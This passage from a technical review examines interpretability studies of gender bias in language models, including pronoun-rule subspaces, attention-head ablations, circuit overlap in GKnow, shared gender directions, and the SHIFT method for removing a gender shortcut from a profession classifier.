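| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
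| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Most of the scores are well above a third, and no rule scores highest in every model. Trinley and colleagues conclude that all three rules exist in the models as causal subspaces. But the sets isolate the rules less well than intended. Across six models and three sets, the rule that a set was meant to isolate scored highest in only 10 of 18 comparisons. On the set for stereotypes, for example, Gemma-2-9B scored 1.00 for recency and 0.60 for stereotype. In Qwen2.5-7B, every rule scored at least 0.82 on every set, even where the rules predict different pronouns. This is possible because the method trains a separate rotation for each rule. The scores show that several replacements can steer the answer, but not how much each rule contributes when nobody intervenes.

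The researchers also report that the rules sit at different depths in the network, but their figures are inconsistent. For OLMo-2-7B, one table lists context, stereotype and recency at layers 14, 14 and 16, and another lists them at layers 8, 6 and 0.

To see whether the subspaces were distinct, Trinley and colleagues tested each rule's rotation on all three sets without further training. The context and stereotype rotations tended to do well or badly on the same sets, while the recency rotation behaved differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the context and stereotype rotations scored 0.32 and 0.39 on the recency set, and the recency rotation scored 0.90. On the stereotype set, the context and stereotype rotations scored 0.94 and 0.81, and the recency rotation scored 0.53. The pattern is weaker in Gemma-2-9B, where the context rotation scored 0.51 on the context set and the stereotype rotation scored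 0.70.

Trinley and colleagues infer that context and stereotype occupy overlapping subspaces. If so, removing a stereotype by erasing its subspace could also damage the model's ability to use a pronoun stated in the text. But similar scores are indirect evidence of overlap, because two different sets of directions can have similar effects on the answer. Comparing the directions directly would be a stronger test.

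### Heads that copy pronouns

Trinley and colleagues suggest that the overlap arises because context and stereotype both rely on attention heads that retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun, while recency relies on heads that repeat the latest pronoun. They looked for both kinds of head by patching heads between prompts that contained the same sentences in a different order. They then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero, one after another, on 50 new prompts.

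Disabling the heads that seemed to retrieve the occupation's pronoun had the following effects on accuracy:

| Model | Heads disabled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Disabling the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by at most 0.07, so general damage doesn't explain the large drops. An accuracy of 0.16 is also lower than random guessing would give, so the two smaller OLMo models now favoured a wrong pronoun. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop is two prompts out of 50, no larger than the drop for random heads. Either its pronoun retrieval is spread over many heads or the search missed the important ones.

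The role of the heads that seemed to repeat the latest pronoun was harder to establish. In OLMo-2-1B, it took disabling 72 heads to lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44, and disabling 72 random heads lowered it by 0.22. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which suggests that the head had been making the model less likely to choose the right pronoun. Accuracy also rose in Llama-3.1-8B, but the paper reports an increase of 0.40, while the scores it gives for before and after, 0.48 and 0.76, differ by only 0.28.

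These results support the idea that heads compete over the answer, but they are much weaker evidence that stereotypes use the same heads as context. In the paper's example prompt, the technician's pronoun is "he", which is also the stereotypical one. If the model stops answering "he" when the heads are turned off, it may have lost either the stereotype or the pronoun given in the text. Repeating the test with a technician whose pronoun is "she" would show which it lost.

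### How much the stereotype contributes

Finally, Trinley and colleagues asked how the three rules combine. They fitted a simple formula, which they call a mixture model, to the probabilities that each language model gives to the three pronouns. If context, recency and stereotype predict the pronouns g, r and s, the score of a pronoun a is

score(a) = w_G · [a = g] + w_R(r) · [a = r] + w_S(s) · [a = s]

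Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w measure how strongly each rule favours its pronoun, and exponentiating and normalising the scores gives the predicted probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights to outputs of all ten models after swapping in the whole residual stream from another prompt, so the formula describes the models under that intervention.

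The predictions had a similarity of between 0.915 and 0.995 to the models' actual probabilities. Similarity here is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Trinley and colleagues write that the mixture explains 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour, but these figures are similarity scores, not the share of predictions that were correct. A formula can score highly even when it ranks the wrong pronoun first. If a model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40%, and the formula predicts the reverse, the similarity is 0.97. Vague predictions can also score highly. If a model gives the three pronouns 60%, 20% and 20%, a formula that always predicts one third for each has a similarity of 0.95.

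The researchers then removed one or two rules from the formula at a time. Removing both recency and stereotype lowered the similarity most in nearly all the models, while removing context often made little difference. They conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype and little on context, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

The formula gives context one weight but gives recency and stereotype three each, one per pronoun, so those two can also absorb a general preference for a particular pronoun. Context alone still reached a similarity of 0.70 to 0.98, depending on the model. In OLMo-2-13B it reached 0.959, higher than recency alone (0.946), stereotype alone (0.928) and the full formula (0.953). The full formula can reproduce context alone by setting its other weights to zero, so with the best possible weights it would fit the same data at least as well. Some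 of the differences must therefore come from the fitting procedure or the choice of test data. Removing context from the formula for this model raised the similarity by 0.022, about as much as removing recency or stereotype lowered it.

The context weight may also be partly redundant. When the three rules predict three different pronouns, the context's pronoun is the one that neither recency nor stereotype predicts. The published formula allows negative weights. If recency and stereotype both had a weight of −2, a formula without context would still give the context's pronoun a probability of 79%. How much this matters depends on how many items with three different predictions the fit included.

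The models' ordinary answers are hard to explain if context plays only a minor role. A distractor's pronoun is always wrong, so a model that used only recency would never be right. A model that used only a stereotype would be right about a third of the time, when the stereotype happened to match the correct pronoun. With one distractor, Gemma-2-9B was right on 80% of the items and Qwen2.5-72B on 82%. The other eight models scored between 43% and 74%.

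The stereotype rule also may not measure stereotypes. Trinley and colleagues define it by the pronoun a model prefers without context. OLMo-2-1B prefers "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and secretary, so its "stereotype" is a default pronoun regardless of occupation. With only the stereotype rule, the formula should predict the same probabilities for every prompt, yet its similarity for this model is 0.991. OLMo-2-7B prefers "she" for most occupations, even engineer and firefighter. But with one distractor, it was right on 99% of items where the answer was "he" and only 33% where it was "she", so it evidently favours "he" in this task, contrary to its supposed stereotypes.

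Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that a single mechanism they didn't consider might explain the answers equally well, and that more distractors could change the balance between the rules. Their data are artificial English sentences, and the results might differ in other languages.

Another study supports the role of recency but not that of stereotypes. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, had five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters choose "he" or "she" for a person whose gender the text doesn't reveal. For example, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has completed the repair. Without further context, four models' choices correlated with people's ratings of how female the role is. They then added a sentence with a pronoun for the other person, such as one that mentions the customer and "her" car. The correlation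 disappeared, except that a weaker one remained in Llama-3.1-8B when the added pronoun was masculine. The other person's pronoun usually predicted the answer better than the stereotype or any other feature they measured.

The two studies measure stereotypes differently, which may explain the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues use people's ratings of roles, while Trinley and colleagues use each model's preferred pronoun. A model that tends to use "he" for everyone could still do so when a distractor is present, even if its answers no longer depended on whether the person was a nurse or a mechanic.

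## How far factual and stereotypical gender share the same components

Researchers can also compare the circuit found on prompts about a sister with the one found on prompts about a nurse. Veloso and Schütze did this with their benchmark, GKnow, and concluded that factual and stereotypical gender are "severely entangled" in the models they studied. If that is right, removing the stereotype may also damage a model's ability to identify a sister as female. But "entangled" can mean at least three things, each implying a different amount of damage.

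### What "entangled" can mean

- Shared edges: the same connections matter for "The sister said that" and "The nurse said that".
- Shared direction: "sister" and "nurse" both move the residual stream along the same direction, so a component that reads this direction can't tell a fact from a stereotype.
- Shared read-out: different components supply the gender of "sister" and of "nurse", and the same later components turn it into "she".

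In Llama-3.1-8B, each edge carries a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the same edge can carry lexical gender along one direction and stereotypical gender along another. The two can also use the same direction but different edges, if different heads write them.

The claim that factual and stereotypical gender share edges needs evidence that their circuits overlap more than circuits of similar size for unrelated tasks, and that each circuit works on the other's prompts. The contrast prompts must also vary the two kinds of gender separately, for example by changing "sister" to "brother" for factual gender and "nurse" to "mechanic" for stereotypical gender.

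To test whether factual and stereotypical gender share a direction, a researcher would derive one direction from lexically gendered nouns and another from stereotyped ones, then measure the angle between them. If the direction is shared, changing only the value along the first one should also change the pronoun the model predicts after "nurse".

If factual and stereotypical gender start in separate components and share only a later read-out, disabling one early component should affect "sister" but not "nurse", and disabling another should do the opposite. Disabling a later component should affect both. A researcher could then, in principle, disable the source of the stereotype without affecting factual gender, which would be impossible if both used the same direction throughout.

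### The GKnow benchmark

GKnow sorts its prompts by the source of the gender information, which Veloso and Schütze call the assumption, and by what the model has to predict. Both use the same five categories: pronouns, explicit gender words such as "woman" and "female", first names, other lexically gendered nouns, and stereotyped terms. Excluding combinations where the two categories are the same leaves 20 subsets. The study used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts.

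The circuit comparison covers the eight subsets in which the model predicts a pronoun or a gender word. In the other twelve, the expected word had an average probability of 0.22% or less, so there was little behaviour to explain. The table gives the paper's example for each of the eight subsets, with the expected word in brackets.

| Source of gender | Predicting a pronoun | Predicting a gender word |
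|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | She identifies as (female) |
| Explicit gender word | The woman is nice, isn't (she) | – |
| Name | Mary is nice, isn't (she) | Mary identifies as (female) |
| Lexically gendered noun | The sister is nice, isn't (she) | The sister identifies as (female) |
| Stereotyped term | The nurse is nice, isn't (she) | The nurse identifies as (female) |

The stereotyped terms are 40 occupations and 62 adjectives, such as "nurturing" and "ambitious". A few of them, including "maid", "feminine" and "masculine", are arguably factually gendered. GKnow counts the similar words "milkmaid" and "maidservant" as lexically gendered. These terms are too few to explain the results, but they mix a little factual gender into the stereotyped prompts.

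For each subset, Veloso and Schütze tried EAP-IG circuits of 10,000 edges, 20,000 edges and so on, and kept the smallest one that met their 80% threshold. In the two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7b, 10,000 edges are less than 1% of the total and 100,000 are less than 7%.

### How similar the circuits are

Veloso and Schütze compared the circuits by edge overlap and by cross-task faithfulness, which measures how faithful a circuit found on one set of prompts is when run on another.

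The most striking result is in Llama, where the circuit for predicting a gender word from a stereotyped term scored 1.00 on prompts where a pronoun gives the gender, higher than the 0.91 scored by the circuit found on those prompts. The pronoun-based circuit, however, scored only 0.42 on the stereotyped prompts, and the two circuits had an edge overlap of only 0.08.

Size could explain all three numbers. If a circuit of 10,000 edges lay entirely inside one of 125,000, their overlap would be 10,000/125,000, or 0.08. The large circuit would then handle the small circuit's task, but the small one would lack most of the edges the large one's task needs. The perfect score therefore shows that the stereotype circuit contains enough of the model to pass on a pronoun's gender, but not that the two tasks need the same edges.

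Size may also affect the averages. Veloso and Schütze report that circuits for predicting gender words had an average faithfulness of 77.2% on gender-word prompts and 72.9% on pronoun prompts, and they infer that circuits work better within the same type of prediction. But the first average includes each circuit's score on its own prompts. Without those scores it falls to 74.6%, leaving a gap of less than two points. The results for pronoun circuits support the inference much better. In the individual scores for Llama, these circuits averaged 85% on pronoun prompts but only 46% on gender-word prompts.

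The most relevant comparison for stereotypes is between lexically gendered nouns and stereotyped terms, with the type of prediction held constant:

| | Llama, pronoun | Llama, gender word | Olmo, pronoun | Olmo, gender word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Lexical prompts: lexical circuit | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Lexical prompts: stereotype circuit | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
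| Stereotyped prompts: stereotype circuit | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Stereotyped prompts: lexical circuit | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The stereotype circuits do about as well on lexical prompts as the lexical circuits do. The lexical circuits do somewhat worse on stereotyped prompts but still recover at least 70% of the behaviour.

When the model predicts a gender word, the lexical circuit overlaps more with the stereotype circuit than with the circuits for other factual prompts. In Llama, its edge overlap is 0.42 with the stereotype circuit, 0.17 with the name circuit and 0.16 with the pronoun circuit. This could mean that the model hardly distinguishes facts from stereotypes, or it could result from the choice of contrast prompts. For both lexical and stereotyped prompts, Veloso and Schütze usually replaced a female term with "male" and a male one with "woman", whereas they replaced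 names with other names. The lexical and stereotype circuits therefore both have to account for the effect of "male" and "woman", which would make them more alike even if the model treated "sister" and "nurse" quite differently.

### Comparison with unrelated tasks

Circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap too, so these figures need a baseline. In a separate experiment, Veloso and Schütze disabled random neurons, but they didn't run their circuits on a task unrelated to gender, so GKnow can't show how much of the similarity between its circuits is specific to gender.

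*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) is the nearest substitute. It uses EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks, including subject–verb agreement, naming capitals and comparing years, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two of these models, Llama-3 8B and OLMo 7B, are the same as or closely related to those in the GKnow study. One task concerns factual gender and uses prompts such as "The heroine went home because", with "hero" as the contrast to "heroine".

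The median edge overlap between two tasks was 0.11. Median cross-task faithfulness was between 0.01 and 0.14, so a circuit for one task was usually almost useless for another. GKnow's gender circuits are clearly more alike than circuits for such different tasks. Its lexical and stereotype circuits have edge overlaps of about 0.4, and the lowest cross-task faithfulness between any two of its subsets is 0.23 in Llama and 0.56 in Olmo.

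How much more is uncertain, because the studies used different prompts and different faithfulness thresholds (80% and 85%). Hanna and colleagues also point out that larger circuits naturally contain more of a smaller circuit's edges. Their circuits averaged 0.7% to 3% of a model's edges, depending on the task, and some of GKnow's may be larger.

GKnow's subsets also share sentence templates and expected words, which the ten tasks mostly don't. A closer control would keep the templates but change the property being tested, for example by comparing "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "The nurses are nice, aren't". If a gender circuit also produced the correct singular or plural pronoun, much of what the gender circuits share might be used to produce any pronoun.

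### Deriving a direction from a logit difference

In an earlier study, *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) looked for shared directions. Their method starts with a difference between logits, which they call an observable, and works backwards through the model's weights to find what the model must read to produce that difference.

Let x be the final residual stream and U the matrix that turns it into logits. Let n be a list with 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other token. Then

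logit(she) − logit(he) = nᵀUx = (Uᵀn) · x

The vector Uᵀn is called a feature vector. Its dot product with the stream gives the lead of "she" over "he", if we ignore the model's rescaling steps.

The next step is to trace back through an attention head. Suppose the head attends to a name whose stream is z and adds a·Wz to the final stream, where a is the attention weight and W is the head's weight matrix. This adds a·(WᵀUᵀn) · z to the lead of "she", so the feature vector for the head's input is WᵀUᵀn. If z comes from an earlier head, multiplying this vector by that head's transposed matrix gives the feature vector for the earlier head's input.

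In a two-dimensional example, let Uᵀn be (2, 0), and let the head map (z₁, z₂) to (0.5z₁ + z₂, z₂). With an attention weight of 1, the head adds 2 × (0.5z₁ + z₂) = z₁ + 2z₂ to the lead of "she", so the feature vector is (1, 2). A name with values (3, 1) raises the lead by 5, and one with (−3, −1) lowers it by 5.

MLP layers are nonlinear, so Dunefsky and Cohan replace each one with its slope at a point between a male-name input and a female-name input where the layer favours neither answer. The method treats attention weights as fixed, so it can't explain why a head attends to the name.

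### One direction for pronouns and occupations

Dunefsky and Cohan applied the method to GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. For pronouns, they used prompts such as "Man, [NAME] is so funny, isn't". For occupational stereotypes, they used prompts such as "My friend [NAME] is an excellent" and measured the total logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor".

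Patching showed that important routes for both tasks started at the name and passed through the same two attention heads, in layers 6 and 9. The two tasks' feature vectors for the input to the first head had a cosine similarity of 0.966. For routes that began one step earlier, at an MLP layer, the similarity was 0.977. These vectors are about 15 and 12 degrees apart, whereas two random vectors of 2,048 numbers would be almost perpendicular.

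The vector for occupations also predicted the model's behavior, as its dot product with the activations at the name explained 88% of the variation in the occupation score across the test prompts. In about a million tokens of ordinary text, the dot product was highest mostly on female names such as "Rita" and "Catherine", and lowest mostly on male words such as "husband", "brother" and "his". The vector therefore seems to represent the gender of names and of some nouns whose meaning includes gender.

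Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model uses the same features to predict pronouns and occupations. But the high similarity between the vectors for the two tasks may partly come from the heads that both routes use. Suppose the vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) after these heads, at a right angle to each other, and the heads amplify the first number tenfold. Working back through the heads gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Both tasks would depend on almost the same information from the name, although later parts of the model used it differently. Deriving a vector for an unrelated task through the same heads would show how much similarity the heads create by themselves.

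The result also concerns a different kind of stereotype from the one in "The nurse said that". All the prompts contain names, which count as factual gender, and the stereotype is in the predicted occupation. The model processes "Mary" as female and then assigns a higher probability to "nurse". This shows that a stereotype can use factual gender as its input, but not that the model encodes the gender associated with "nurse" in the same direction as the gender of "Mary" or "sister".

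### Changing the gender of a name

In an appendix, Dunefsky and Cohan tested whether they could use the occupation vector to reduce bias without harming pronoun prediction. They took pairs of prompts, one with a male name and one with a female name, and measured how far apart the two names were along the vector. They then added that distance to the male name's activations, rather than removing the feature. They also tried adding twice the distance.

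| | Occupation score | Lead of "she" over "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Male names | −2.9 | −5.1 |
| Male names, distance added once | −0.5 | not reported |
| Male names, distance added twice | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Female names | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Adding the distance twice made the model respond to the male names almost exactly as it did to female ones on both tasks. A vector derived from occupations thus also controlled pronouns, which supports the claim that the two tasks share a direction.

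The experiment is weaker evidence about the side effects of removing a bias. After the change, the model still associated gender with occupations as strongly as before, but it assigned the men the jobs it usually assigns women. An intervention that makes a model treat Mike as a woman should also change his pronoun. To measure the side effects of removal, the researchers would have to set the value for all names to a neutral midpoint and check whether the model still predicted "he" for Mike.

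Adding the distance once moved the male names' score only 30% of the way to the female score. If the model were linear and used only this direction, it would have moved the score all the way. The smaller change suggests that this direction carries only part of the gender information. The rest of the gap may come from nonlinear processing or from gender information along other directions.

### Why name circuits can differ when the feature is the same

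Veloso and Schütze also say that circuits found on prompts with names recovered the least performance on other tasks. This GKnow result seems hard to reconcile with the near-identical features, because circuits found on names might be expected to transfer well if names feed a common gender direction.

The individual scores reduce the conflict. In Llama, the two name circuits averaged about 0.60 on the other seven subsets, while the circuit for explicit gender words scored lower, at 0.54. In Olmo, the name circuit for predicting pronouns transferred worst, at 0.79, but the name circuit for predicting gender words averaged 0.92, close to the best. The paper's summary therefore doesn't hold for every name circuit.

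The two studies also measure different things. A feature vector describes the information the model extracts from the name. Edge overlap counts shared connections throughout the model, including those that handle the question's format and produce the answer. In Llama, the name circuits for predicting pronouns and gender words start from the same 20 names but share only 31% of their edges. The model could extract one gender feature from "Mary" and then use different connections to produce "she" and "female".

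A circuit found on name prompts may also lack early components that other prompts need. The contrast prompts replace one name with another, so the search selects components that distinguish "Mary" from "John". It may miss components that retrieve the gender of "sister" or "nurse". A circuit without those components would transfer poorly even if the model later represented every kind of gender information along the same direction.

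### Do "sister" and "nurse" share a direction?

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) provides more direct evidence about nouns. To remove stereotypes from language models while keeping factual gender, it separates directions in MLP layers by how strongly each varies with the stereotypical gender of 219 occupations and with the factual gender of 13 word pairs, such as "king" and "queen".

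In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions with strong signals, while stereotypical gender was spread over many weak ones. In each of twelve layers, the method kept 12 to 22 directions in which factual gender was much stronger than the stereotype and erased several hundred others. This removed about 99% of the stereotype signal and 54% to 69% of the factual signal.

Factual and stereotypical gender seem to partly share directions. Erasing 99% of the stereotypical signal also erased some of the factual signal, which would not have happened if their directions were completely separate. But it erased less than the 99% we would expect if the directions were exactly the same.

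The exact share depends on the cutoff for keeping a direction, which Limisiewicz and colleagues set low because they cared most about removing bias. Factual gender might also look more concentrated just because there were fewer examples, since thirteen pairs can't vary in as many ways as 219 occupations.

Any direction learned from labelled words can also mix factual and stereotypical gender. *Is She Even Relevant? (2026)*, a study of a Dutch language model, acknowledges that its gender direction, learned from occupation words, some with female suffixes, may blend the suffixes with stereotypes about the occupations. A small angle between a factual and a stereotypical direction is therefore convincing evidence of overlap only if the words used to learn one of them carry little of the other kind of gender.

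### A stereotype circuit or a gender circuit?

The circuits found on stereotyped prompts also process factual gender. In Llama, the stereotype circuit for predicting pronouns scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on the three kinds of factual pronoun prompts, compared with 0.89 on the stereotyped prompts. Olmo's circuit scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the factual prompts. These circuits are more accurately described as turning gender from several sources into a pronoun, so "stereotype circuit" is a misleading name.

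Individual neurons also suggest a shared read-out. Veloso and Schütze ranked MLP neurons by their contribution to the expected word and checked which tokens each neuron's output favours or suppresses. One neuron in the 30th of Olmo's 32 layers separates "she" and "her" from "he" and "his". It was among the important neurons for predicting pronouns from names, lexically gendered nouns and stereotyped terms.

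But some shared neurons don't distinguish gender. Another Olmo neuron favours "they", "he" and "she" together, and several in Llama separate "he" from "him" or "his". Such neurons may help choose the right form of pronoun for the sentence, which every pronoun prompt requires. Finding them in both circuits isn't evidence that a model uses the same gender information for facts and stereotypes.

It is still unclear whether "sister" and "nurse" also use the same components before the read-out. They use different components in the invented model from the section on contrast prompts, yet that model would produce results much like those in GKnow. With "man" as the contrast, its circuit for "nurse" would include the lexical component and so would also work on lexical prompts. Its circuit for "woman" would leave out the stereotype component and so would do worse on stereotyped prompts.

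Even if lexical and stereotypical gender came from separate sources, the "man" contrast would still give the lexical circuit a fairly high score on stereotyped pronoun prompts. If lexical gender affected the pronoun three times as strongly as the average stereotype, the score would be 0.75, the same as Llama's lexical circuit scored on those prompts. The match is a coincidence of the chosen weights, but the example shows that high cross-task faithfulness doesn't rule out separate sources.

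Changing the contrast would distinguish the two possibilities. Running the lexical circuit on "The nurse said that" with "The mechanic said that" as the contrast would remove lexical gender's contribution to the score. In the invented model, the circuit would score 0, because the missing stereotype component would take its value from "mechanic". If the real model uses the same components for both kinds of gender, the score should stay high. The test could use GKnow's 20 occupations stereotyped as female and 20 stereotyped as male.

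## A profession classifier trained on biographies where gender gives the answer away

In the pronoun tasks, it is hard to tell how much of an answer comes from a stereotype, because researchers must work with the associations the model has already learned. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created the association themselves. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier could learn to recognise the profession, as intended, or only the gender. They then looked for the gender shortcut inside the model and removed it.

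### The biographies

The texts come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each biography originally opened with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". A classifier has to predict the occupation from only the rest of the text, which in this example mentions Nancy's degree and her experience in patient support. The collection records each person's gender as female or male, based on the pronouns in the text.

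The gender in these biographies is therefore factual in the sense used in circuit studies. A classifier relies on a stereotype when it uses gender to guess the job, the reverse of guessing "she" from "nurse". De-Arteaga and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers do this. One based only on which words occur in a biography correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. When the researchers removed first names and swapped words like "he" and "she", 4.6% to 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier.

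Marks and colleagues made two smaller sets from this collection. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They ran the ambiguous set through Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and averaged the residual stream near the end of the network over all tokens. They then trained a linear classifier on these averages without changing the language model.

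### Features instead of neurons

To find the shortcut, the researchers needed parts of the model that a person could interpret. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each direction v is called a feature, and the number f in front of it measures how active the feature is. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features don't reproduce. The autoencoder is trained to keep the error small and to use few features at a time. Each activation vector in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, and the autoencoder has 32,768 features for it, most of them at zero on any given word. Setting f₁ to zero removes f₁v₁ from the vector and leaves the rest unchanged, including the error.

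The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. Anything the model stores in these errors remains in the circuit as a block that nobody can interpret.

### The SHIFT procedure

Marks and colleagues call their procedure SHIFT, for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's answers on the ambiguous set, and keep the features with large effects.
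2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the ambiguous set with those features still at zero.

The first step uses no contrast prompt, so it avoids having to choose between "man" and "mechanic". The effect of a feature is the change in −log p from setting the feature to zero, where p is the probability of the right profession. If removing a feature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7, its effect is 0.36 − 0.11 = 0.25. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges, and averaged them over the biographies.

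The resulting circuit had 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and at the words it made more or less likely. Many detected gendered pronouns or names. One responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they removed it. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They removed 55 features and kept 12.

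### Profession and gender accuracy

They then scored the classifier on the balanced set in two ways. Profession accuracy is the share of biographies it classified correctly. Gender accuracy is the share on which its answer matched the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on the second measure. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

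| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Best neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Best features removed | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck, an alternative method, describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". For the next two rows, the researchers used the balanced set's gender labels to choose the 55 neurons or features that contributed most to gender accuracy. SHIFT doesn't use those labels, yet it matched the profession accuracy of the features chosen with them. If the four groups are equally large, the worst-group figure of 62.9% for those features must be a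 mistake, because another group would need an accuracy above 100% to produce the other two scores.

The first two columns also let us calculate how the classifier did when gender and profession pointed to different answers. With groups of equal size, accuracy on male professors and female nurses is the profession score plus the gender score minus 50. Accuracy on female professors and male nurses is the profession score minus the gender score plus 50. The original classifier was right on 99.3% of male professors and female nurses but 24.5% of female professors and male nurses, a gap of about 75 points. SHIFT reduced the gap to 8 points, and retraining then reduced it to 4, even though the retraining used only the ambiguous set, where gender still predicted every answer.

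The 2025 version of the paper adds a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, where the researchers removed 43 of 46 features. Gender accuracy fell from 81.9% to 51.5%, but profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, compared with 90.2% for the concept bottleneck. Retraining brought profession accuracy to 95.0%, the same as training on balanced data. Removing the features had evidently disrupted more than the classifier's use of gender, but retraining repaired the damage.

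### Why two scores are better than faithfulness

A circuit that detects gender and one that detects profession would both classify every biography in the ambiguous set correctly, so faithfulness on that set couldn't distinguish them. The balanced set distinguishes them because it includes female professors and male nurses, for whom the two circuits would give opposite answers.

The two scores also show whether an intervention removed the shortcut or broke the classifier. Making the answers random would push both scores toward 50%. With SHIFT in Pythia-70M, gender accuracy fell by 33 points and profession accuracy rose by 27, so the removed features had mainly been supporting the shortcut.

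A gender accuracy near 50% means that the classifier's answers don't track gender, but the model's activations may still encode it. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. The classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on a sample balanced by occupation and gender. The words that helped them most included "women", "husband" and "mother".

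A profession classifier has no legitimate use for gender, so the researchers could remove factual gender, including pronouns and names, without harming the task. They didn't have to separate it from stereotypical gender, as they would in a general language model, which needs the gender of "sister" to choose a pronoun.

### What the test leaves out

A person has to recognise the shortcut, which was relatively easy here because a feature for "she" clearly shouldn't decide whether someone is a nurse. Human raters scored the interpretability of the most influential features for this task at an average of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. But random features averaged only 52.8, and the raters were machine-learning researchers. A shortcut that depends on less readable features, or on the autoencoders' errors, would be easier to miss.

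Gender also predicted profession perfectly in the training data, and it was the only shortcut. In the full collection, 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data are women, so a classifier that relied only on gender would make mistakes during training, which would push it to learn other cues. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests another way of avoiding shortcuts on these biographies, shows how much the experiment's design matters. Vocabulary predicts profession so well that the experimenters gave 25% of the training biographies a wrong profession to make gender a competitive cue. Marks and colleagues' results don't show how well a person could find a weaker shortcut, or several that overlap.

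Some words carry information about both gender and profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that women and men in the same occupation may have different specialisations. If more female than male nurses work in women's health, a feature for that field helps identify nurses and also indicates gender. Removing the feature would make the classifier rely less on gender but would also discard evidence about the profession. This problem doesn't arise with "she", which is about gender, or "RN", which is about profession, and a comparison of professors with nurses contains many words that are just as clear.

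### Deleting the words instead

A much simpler method works about as well on this test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post that appeared by March 2025, describes a linear classifier trained on an early layer of Pythia-70M, using the ambiguous set with pronouns and gendered titles deleted. The classifier's profession accuracy on balanced data was 93.7%, and its worst-group accuracy was 89.2%, almost the same as for SHIFT with retraining. On the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, the method reached only 86.5%, so the choice of layer accounts for some of its success.

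The post also divides the 55 removed features into 10 that represent individual tokens at the input and 45 from later in the model. Removing only the 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Removing only the 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of SHIFT's effect could therefore come from the equivalent of deleting a few words. The later features have an effect of their own, but the experiment is weak evidence that SHIFT would work on a shortcut that isn't visible in individual words.

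A commenter under the post pointed out that SHIFT keeps one advantage over deleting words. Inspecting a circuit might reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected, whereas deleting words requires already knowing that gender is the problem. The biographies can't test this advantage, because the experimenters put the shortcut there.

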